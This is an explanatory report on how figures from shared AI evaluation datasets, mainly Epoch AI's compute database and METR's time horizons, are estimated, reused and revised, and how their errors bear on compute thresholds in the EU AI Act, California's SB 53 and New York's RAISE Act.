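# How errors in shared AI evaluation data reach governance decisions

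## Which datasets does AI governance rely on, and who reuses them?

AI governance is the laws, public policies and company rules that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on numbers. A legislator who wants to impose special duties on the most powerful AI models needs some measure of their size, and a company that promises stronger safeguards above a certain level of ability has to know when a model reaches that level. A handful of organisations produce most of the public figures on model size and ability, which international bodies, universities, journalists and AI companies then reuse.

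An upstream dataset is one whose figures other publications reuse instead of measuring for themselves. Reuse makes sense because measuring is slow and expensive, and a ministry that repeated the work would probably do it worse. But a mistake in the figures is repeated wherever they are reused, and a reader who sees the same number in four reports may not realise that it comes from one source.

### What the figures measure

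Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, which takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation per second without a break, they would need roughly two billion years to do that many.

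Lawmakers care about training compute because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it. Some laws and policies therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they impose duties.

The usual measure of an AI model's ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) similarly defines it as a dataset plus a metric. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctoral-level science questions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, cites OpenAI's own figures, which show GPT-5 answering 86% of the questions correctly and the older GPT-4o 70%.

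A benchmark no longer separates good models once they all score close to 100%, and two models have often been tested on different benchmarks. A composite index addresses both problems by combining results from many benchmarks into one capability score, a little like a school averaging marks from different subjects. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The score has no unit and is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

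The time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, uses human working time as its unit. If a model nearly always completes tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, completes half of those that take two hours, and fails at almost everything that takes a week, its 50% time horizon is two hours. This refers to how long the tasks take the person, and the model itself may take minutes or all night.

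Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and has people do the tasks to see how long they need. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t))),

where t is the human completion time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the two numbers that make the curve fit best. The chance is one half where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the 50% horizon. Anyone can read an 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always shorter. In 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, so a quoted horizon is of little use without its percentage.

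### The producers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, supplies more of the figures in this field than any other organisation named here. It maintains a database of AI models and their training compute, a hub of benchmark results covering more than 40 tests, the ECI, and datasets on chips and data centres. It releases everything for free under an open licence, which partly explains why so many others build on it. According to its report on its work in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), the hub combines scores from developers and third parties with results from tests that Epoch runs itself.

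The same report lists funders of Epoch's work. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind commissioned the research that led to the ECI. METR is funding a new benchmark of long software tasks, and Stanford's AI Index, one of the heaviest users of Epoch's data, has paid for analyses. Branford and Kraft object strongly to the FrontierMath arrangement because OpenAI funded the benchmark, the two organisations did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems. In their view, the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This is a serious complaint about FrontierMath scores from that time, but it does not directly affect the compute database, where the main problem is missing information.

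METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, publishes time horizons, raw data and analysis code on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It keeps two versions, Time Horizon 1.0 from March 2025 and the current 1.1, which has more tasks. METR warns that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

Benchmark authors, who write the tasks and answer keys, are mostly researchers scattered across universities and companies, and their standards vary. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it.

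Finally, AI companies supply some of the data used to assess them. They publish scores for their own models, but the technical chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in the developers' own. Companies also have information about their models that outsiders can only estimate. The report's research chapter counts 95 notable models from 2025, 80 of which were released without their training code. For several of the largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training. This leaves more for outsiders to estimate, and few of them produce such estimates.

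### From measurement to decision

The path of a figure from raw measurement to a decision is its dependency chain. It has five steps:

1. **Measurement.** Someone records a raw fact, such as the number of chips in a training run, or whether a model passed a task that took a programmer 40 minutes.
2. **Estimate.** An analyst turns raw facts into a figure, such as a FLOP total or a time horizon.
3. **Index or dashboard.** Someone combines the figure with others or puts it on a public chart. The website of Globaia, for instance, displays METR's horizon along with Anthropic's adapted version of the ECI.
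4. **Report.** Authors pick figures and build an argument on them.
5. **Decision.** A legislator, regulator, funder or company acts on the argument.

METR's best-known result is that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found this by timing people and testing models on 170 tasks, then fitting curves to the results. Epoch copies the horizons to its own hub. Hobbs and colleagues, who cite METR directly, reprinted the seven-month trend and described their four scenarios for AI in 2030 partly by the length of software tasks. The OECD states that their paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which more than 100 experts assess the science for governments. That report includes both the seven-month trend and the four scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues also thank the report's writing team for its input, so the influence went both ways.

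METR has since moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. A forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, points out that the new version gives a much faster trend. Both reports still contain the earlier doubling time of seven months.

The damage this does depends on how later authors used the number. Hobbs and colleagues also used interviews, a literature review and foresight methods, and they describe their trend extrapolation as a supplement. They also decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. A shorter doubling time would change their illustration of task lengths more than their conclusion that anything from a stall to an acceleration is plausible.

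### Four kinds of reuse

The lightest form of reuse is citing a figure. Hobbs and colleagues write that the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and they credit Epoch. In its own summary, Epoch estimates roughly fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The two statements are compatible because they cover different models and years, but Hobbs and colleagues give no interval. The range widens when growth is compounded. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, fivefold by about 3,100 and sixfold by about 7,800. The number of years can also be inconsistent. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says in one passage that compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. These figures match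 fivefold annual growth over three years and five years, respectively.

Replotting a dataset means taking the whole table and drawing new charts from it. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, both do this with Epoch's table of AI models. The reuser copies every entry, including unreliable ones, but can get corrections by downloading the table again.

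Others put the data into their own models to calculate quantities that the source never published. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says in Epoch's report that the group used the ECI to work out the recent rate of software progress, as an input to its next forecasting model. In the same report, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says that the company applies the ECI's method to its unreleased models to support a wide range of decisions. Stanford HAI's energy section, which draws on Epoch's model-level data among other sources, estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Five significant digits is a lot of precision for a figure calculated from other estimates. Errors are hardest to trace through this kind of reuse because the original figure no longer appears in the result.

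The last kind of reuse is writing a figure into a rule, as a compute threshold does. Rules can also prescribe a method and leave the number open. Branford and Kraft read the EU's AI Act this way, as requiring developers to benchmark the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Publishers can correct a dashboard overnight and a yearly report in its next edition, but a number in a statute stays until someone with the power to amend it changes it.

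### Who reuses what

The table includes only links that the body reusing the dataset documents itself. "Vintage" means the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date.

| Reusing body | What it takes, and how | Passes on uncertainty? | Names the vintage? | Updates with the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Epoch's model database; replots | Yes, in the notes: bands of ±3x, ±10x and ±31x | Yes: copy of 26 November 2026 | Yes; next update due January 2027 |
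| Epoch AI (benchmark hub) | METR's time horizons; replots | Not in its method notes | No version named there | No schedule given |
| Stanford HAI | Epoch's data on models, hardware and chip capacity; replots and derives new figures | In words, mostly in footnotes | Yes for models: 12 February 2026 | Once a year |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Epoch's growth rates and METR's horizons; cites, reprints and extrapolates | In words; growth rates appear without intervals | Partly: information up to October 2025 | No, the text is fixed |
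| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Epoch's charts of compute, benchmark scores and company revenue, METR's horizons; cites and reprints | For some figures: a range for algorithmic efficiency, a single rate for compute | Partly: evidence from before December 2025 | Only through a new edition |

Our World in Data conveys the uncertainty in Epoch's data best. Its notes on *Notable AI models* reproduce Epoch's three confidence grades, which are 90% intervals. "Confident" figures are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" figures to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" figures to within a factor of about 31. The interval for a speculative entry of 10^25 FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. The chart also colours models by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it, but it counts a model as reported even if only one of Epoch's listed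 methods for it is "Reported".

Even Our World in Data is less clear about dates. The heading on its page gives 12 March 2025 as the last update, but the copy of Epoch's data underneath is from 26 November 2026, so a reader who takes the first date as the age of the data is off by twenty months. Our World in Data also changed the next expected update from December 2026, on its page of 27 November, to January 2027, on its page of 2 December. The two sources also give different sizes for Epoch's database, with more than 3,200 models in Epoch's summary and more than 3,700 in Our World in Data's description.

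Stanford HAI is clear about the date of its data but less clear about uncertainty. It gives the day of its snapshot and warns that yearly counts may not match those in the previous edition, because Epoch keeps adding models, including old ones. Without that warning, someone comparing two editions could mistake a change in the database for a change in a country's output. A journalist in a hurry will take the computing capacity figure from the chapter highlights, which put the global total for AI at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Only a later footnote explains that the estimate comes from revenue data, financial disclosures and analyst reports, and that it reflects broad trends, not exact counts.

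Definitions can also become less precise when data is reused. Epoch's page on time horizons opens by describing a model's score as the longest task it can complete. The page later gives METR's actual definition, which is the human completion time at which the model's fitted success rate crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon will complete some five-hour tasks and fail some twenty-minute ones, so the opening line describes a different quantity with a much sharper cutoff.

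Some public bodies measure AI capabilities themselves rather than relying entirely on these sources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on those tests. The report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. The OECD has also built its own capability indicators, still in a trial version, which relate AI performance to human abilities. Hobbs and colleagues use them alongside the Epoch and METR figures in a working paper that does not represent the official view of the OECD or its members.

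### Links that remain unconfirmed

Epoch names more users than the table lists. Its report on 2025 includes a note from the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* among publications that refer to its work, and its website mentions citations by the UK government. These claims are plausible, but they come from Epoch itself, and a publication may mention Epoch's work without basing an argument on its numbers.

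The same report includes signed testimonials from people who used Epoch's data, which link the data more directly to decisions. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, says that Epoch's reports were a frequent source of parameter values for an analysis of AI timelines, which he calls central to the funder's strategy for AI grants. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center in Germany says that a report based heavily on Epoch's data about computing clusters informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Neither man identifies a grant or policy that depended on a specific figure.

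Some secondary websites claim that the compute thresholds in EU and US rules came from Epoch's data, but no official document has yet confirmed this. Epoch reports paid consultations with the EU AI Office in 2025, but the AI Act dates from 2024, so those consultations cannot explain a number already in it. Epoch could have had an earlier influence, since it has published on compute since its early years and anyone drafting a threshold would have wanted a list of models and their sizes. A recital, impact assessment or drafting note that named the dataset would settle the question.

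## How are public training-compute figures made, and how wrong have they been?

The developers of many of the largest AI models no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Most public figures come from Epoch AI's database, and *Estimation*, a page of its documentation, explains how Epoch AI's staff produce them. They enter the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they count the training operations, estimate compute from the hardware used, or, when they know very little else, infer it from the model's benchmark scores.

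Even a reported figure needs careful reading. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, which some developers count as one operation and Epoch counts as two FLOP, so a reader who misses the difference can be off by a factor of two. It is also unclear how much of the training counts. *Estimation* puts fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column, while the description that Our World in Data reproduces from Epoch defines the total as pretraining (the initial training on text) plus fine-tuning. This difference mattered little when fine-tuning used little compute, but it matters more now that companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers.

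### Counting operations, chips or dollars

Operation counting requires the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Each parameter then takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, as a token passes through. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which adds four. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

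training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where text that the model reads twice counts twice.

The rule works well. Epoch's documentation gives a layer-by-layer calculation of 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% more. Nearly all of the gap comes from counting about 62 million parameters in a lookup table that involves no multiplication. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18.

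The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. For the image model iGPT-L, OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days of work on V100s. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

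Analysts can easily overlook number format, but they need it to look up a chip's correct peak speed, because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not report the format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate, although the run is otherwise clear. Epoch now uses a language model to classify formats, and found an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models.

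To estimate compute from cost, the analyst divides the training budget by the hourly price of a chip and puts the resulting chip-hours into the hardware formula. The budget must cover only that training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At $2 per hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, that sum would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the compute of the largest known training run. Most of the money must have gone on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.

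### DeepSeek-V3 by two methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute in two ways. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

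| Calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens (a mistake) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 3.0–5.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 6.0–9.9 × 10^24 |

The estimate based on active parameters is probably closest to the truth. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, so an analyst using the hardware method would start from the 8-bit peak. That estimate would be two to three times too high, because DeepSeek's actual utilisation was only about 17% of that peak, well below the usual range. An analyst who forgot that the model is a mixture of experts would get a figure 18 times too high and place the model above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law.

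Because the methods multiply their inputs, errors multiply too. Suppose that an analyst knows each of the four hardware inputs only to within a factor of two. If all four are too high, the result is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times too high. Usually some errors cancel out. On a logarithmic scale the formula becomes a sum,

log C = log(chips) + log(time) + log(peak speed) + log(utilisation),

and the variances of independent errors add up. Four independent errors of a typical size of two therefore produce a typical error of 2^√4 = 4. This only holds if the errors really are independent. An analyst who overestimates a company's ambitions may well guess too many chips and too long a run.

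### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For some models, outsiders know the benchmark scores but not the architecture or hardware. Epoch then estimates training compute from the scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to other models for which it has both scores and compute, and uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the model's score. It checks the result by leaving some scores out, and combines it with anything else it knows about the developer's resources.

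The weakness is that compute is only one reason why models do well. In the middle of the curve, where it is roughly straight, one can write a model's score as

s = α + β·log C + ε,

where C is its true training compute, α and β describe the fitted line, and ε is how much better the model scores than is normal for its compute, perhaps because of better algorithms or cleaner data. Reading the compute off the line gives

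log Ĉ = (s − α)/β = log C + ε/β.

The estimate Ĉ is too high whenever a model is more efficient than the models used to fit the curve, as newer models usually are. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a curve fitted to models two years older would put a new model's compute at nine times its true value. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

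Reinforcement learning makes the inference even harder. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were 130, 133 and 140. An outsider with only the scores could easily have concluded that Anthropic had pretrained a much bigger model, but pretraining had hardly changed, and some of the rise may reflect extra compute for reinforcement learning.

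These estimates cause a second problem when researchers use them to study how compute relates to ability. Each point (Ĉ, s) lies exactly on Epoch's curve because Epoch used the curve to calculate Ĉ. Adding fifty such points to a chart provides no new information about compute, but it reduces the scatter and narrows the confidence interval, so the relationship looks better established than it is. The points also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because a model whose compute was calculated from the curve shows no efficiency gain relative to it, however efficient the model really is.

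Epoch AI tells users to exclude benchmark-based compute estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field that lets them do so. Anyone who downloads the table and goes straight to the compute column can easily miss this step. The exclusion also matters for a basic argument in compute governance. Epoch AI cites the link between compute and benchmark scores as evidence that compute is a useful proxy for capability, and this argument works only with compute figures that did not come from benchmarks.

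Several analyses combine compute estimates with measures of capability. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, compares METR's time horizons with Epoch's compute estimates and finds that ten times the compute goes with a horizon about five times as long (10^0.694). If any of those compute estimates were inferred from benchmark scores, they would pull the slope towards the curve Epoch had already fitted. MIRI's post combines Epoch's estimates with capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis and concludes that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers, in the commenter's view, made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. If the commenter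 is right, changes to the data for those two models could greatly alter a much-quoted rate of progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly avoids this circularity. Its statistical model puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how ability grows with compute, so compute estimates cannot influence the capability scores. But estimating gains in algorithmic efficiency still requires outside compute figures, which can reintroduce the circularity.

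### How much is disclosed

Our World in Data's chart marks each model's compute as reported or estimated, but does not give the overall share of either. Those shares would be a poor guide to frontier models anyway, because most of the 3,700 models in the database are older and smaller. When the developer of a large model withholds its parameters, training data and training time, every method above except the developer's own report requires at least one guess.

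Epoch gives each estimate one of three confidence grades, depending on how much it had to guess. If a developer states in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days, Epoch calls the estimate "confident" (within a factor of 3). Utilisation is still unknown, so the estimate ranges from about 3.5 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers, which is narrower than the grade allows. An estimate is "likely" (within a factor of 10) if the number of chips comes from, for example, a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast. "Speculative" estimates (within a factor of about 31) include those inferred from models of similar ability. The estimate for GPT-4, probably the most discussed model of its time, is speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

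The grade covers a model's parameter count, training data size and compute, and Epoch sets the grade by the least certain of the three. A model with a well-established compute figure can therefore be graded "speculative" because nobody knows how much text it was trained on. Filtering by grade to find reliable compute figures will exclude some good ones.

### Checks against inside information

Companies know the true figures, and Anthropic has twice corrected outsiders in public. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, he added a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, saying that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Anthropic had not replied to a request for confirmation when TechCrunch published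 *Anthropic's latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train*, so the evidence then was Mollick's account of what the company had told him.

The two parts of the correction are consistent. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, an H100 cost $2–4 an hour, and utilisation was 30–50%, the cost method gives between 5 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP for training in 16-bit format. Even if Anthropic trained in 8-bit format throughout, the upper end is 9 × 10^25, still below 10^26.

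The broader correction came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI for shared limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Those frontier models used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 4, released in 2025. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many models used "considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This makes the correction larger, because an outside estimate of pretraining alone should have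 been below the total.

One of those outsiders explained in public how the news changed his estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who had published his own figures for Anthropic's models, replied to backslashN that he had put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had worked backwards from the price of using the models to their likely size, and from there to the compute. His old estimate had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. His new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The rule of thumb reproduces both totals:

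old: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
new: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The total fell by a factor of four, although neither input changed by more than a factor of two, partly because the parameter count affects the total both directly and through the number of tokens. Nesov cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, also by a factor of four. When an assumption about a company turns out to be wrong, all the forecasts that rely on it have to change.

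Kaplan's statement gives an upper limit for "most" models but no figure for any particular one, so it can't be used to measure the error in a given estimate. Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. The statement is also consistent with Epoch's confidence intervals. A speculative entry of 3 × 10^26 has a range of about 10^25 to 10^28, which would include a true value of 7 × 10^25.

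More seriously, the estimates were typically wrong in the same direction. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average over many models, but if most estimates are too high, the average is too high as well, and adding more models does not help. Kaplan attributes the low compute of the Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress, which also makes estimates inferred from benchmark scores too high. That does not prove that this method caused the overestimates, and Nesov's came from prices. But anyone who expects strong models to need enormous training runs is likely to overestimate compute with any method that leaves room for guesswork.

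The effect of such corrections on Epoch's own table is difficult to trace. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records changes to the documentation, most recently in July 2025, but does not list revisions of individual models, so someone who used the table in February 2025 cannot learn from the changelog whether a figure has since changed. To find out what the database showed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before and after Mollick's correction, a reader would have to compare saved copies from both dates.

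### The growth rate, revised once already

The best-known revision concerned how fast training compute was growing. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018 and written by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, put the doubling time since the early 2010s at about six months. Compute grows 11.5-fold a year at the first rate and fourfold at the second. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 200,000 times at the first rate and about 1,000 times at the second.

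The main reason was the choice of models. OpenAI had fitted its trend to a small number of record-setting runs, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues used more than 100 systems and several more years of data. They found that in late 2015 a few companies began training models with 10 to 100 times more compute than normal, and that the compute used for these very large models then grew more slowly, doubling roughly every ten months. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero spans that one-time jump and makes it look like steady growth. Even if OpenAI's figures for the individual runs were all correct, the trend would still have been a poor guide to the following years.

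Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6. This is close to the 2022 result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates, because Sevilla co-founded Epoch and its database grew out of the 2022 dataset.

Whether Kaplan's disclosure changes the estimated growth rate depends on when the overestimates began. If public estimates had been double the true values every year, the growth rate would stay the same. If they were accurate in 2020 and had gradually risen to four times the true values by 2026, the error would have inflated each year's growth factor by about 26%, and the true rate would be roughly fourfold a year, the lower end of Epoch's interval, instead of fivefold. This is close to a worst case, because it applies the error in Nesov's Opus estimate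 to every company, and Kaplan was writing only about Claude.

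## What happens to compute thresholds in law when the estimates change?

When the estimate of a model's training compute changes, the model can turn out to be on the other side of a fixed legal threshold. California's law on advanced AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to Kaplan. If he counted operations as the law does, some of the year's most capable models are not frontier models under the law. Anthropic probably still falls under the law, because its largest models may exceed 10^26 operations and some duties apply to the company as a whole. But the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model would not cover the smaller models.

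Compute data can affect a law with a compute threshold when lawmakers set the threshold, when analysts forecast how many models will exceed it, and when someone decides whether a particular model does. Public estimates should matter least for that last decision, because the developer has its own records.

### The laws and their numbers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can avoid the classification, but has to make the case that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

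California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a compute threshold in its definitions. Developers who meet the compute test but not the revenue test must still publish a less detailed report, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* merges the two tests, describing the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP.

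New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute threshold and a revenue test in place of the spending test. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

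| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who calculates | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who can contest the result | The developer, before the Commission; the Commission, on its own initiative | The Attorney General, in court | The Attorney General, in court |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The legislature |

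California considered more flexible arrangements. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Early versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed this power to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will only recommend changes to SB 53's scope, which the legislature can ignore.

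Two US federal thresholds no longer apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from Biden's last days in office, used the same number to decide which models needed protection. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The figure remains in SB 53, which repeats the order's number and wording.

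### Deciding whether one model is above the threshold

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers calculate compute from their hardware use or from the model's architecture. Outsiders use the same two methods, but a developer can read its chip-hours from its own logs. The guidelines accept a figure the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, only a developer whose estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would be unsure which side of the EU threshold it is on. For an outsider's estimate that Epoch grades "confident", that range is about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

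Public estimates therefore matter little when a developer cooperates, but they matter more when it reports nothing. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has reported to it, receive alerts about such models from a panel of independent scientists, and demand documents. But somebody first needs a reason to suspect the model, and if the developer discloses little, that reason may well be a public estimate. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53's civil penalties under the text the Legislature passed, has the same problem.

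If an outside estimate is too high, the regulator asks for records and the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. If the estimate is too low, the regulator doesn't ask for records, even if the model is above the threshold. Public estimates have recently tended to be too high, which does less harm to enforcement than the opposite would, although false alarms still take up a small office's time.

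Even an accurate public estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, because the law may count different operations. The EU total includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI notes that its estimates leave this compute out, as Biden's order did. The article puts synthetic data at about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. A model with the same proportion and a public estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold once that compute was included.

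### Choosing the level

Public estimates probably had more influence on the choice of numbers. In a December 2023 Q&A, the Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and "likely" Google's Gemini. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published the training compute for these models, so the Commission must have relied on outside estimates or private information. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is twice the true value, GPT-4 is almost exactly at the threshold the Commission expected it to exceed.

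The documents do not show that a different estimate would have produced a different threshold. Lawmakers like round numbers, and the alternatives to 10^25 were presumably 10^24 and 10^26. Adjacent powers of ten differ tenfold, so a twofold error would have mattered only if the decision between two of them had been close.

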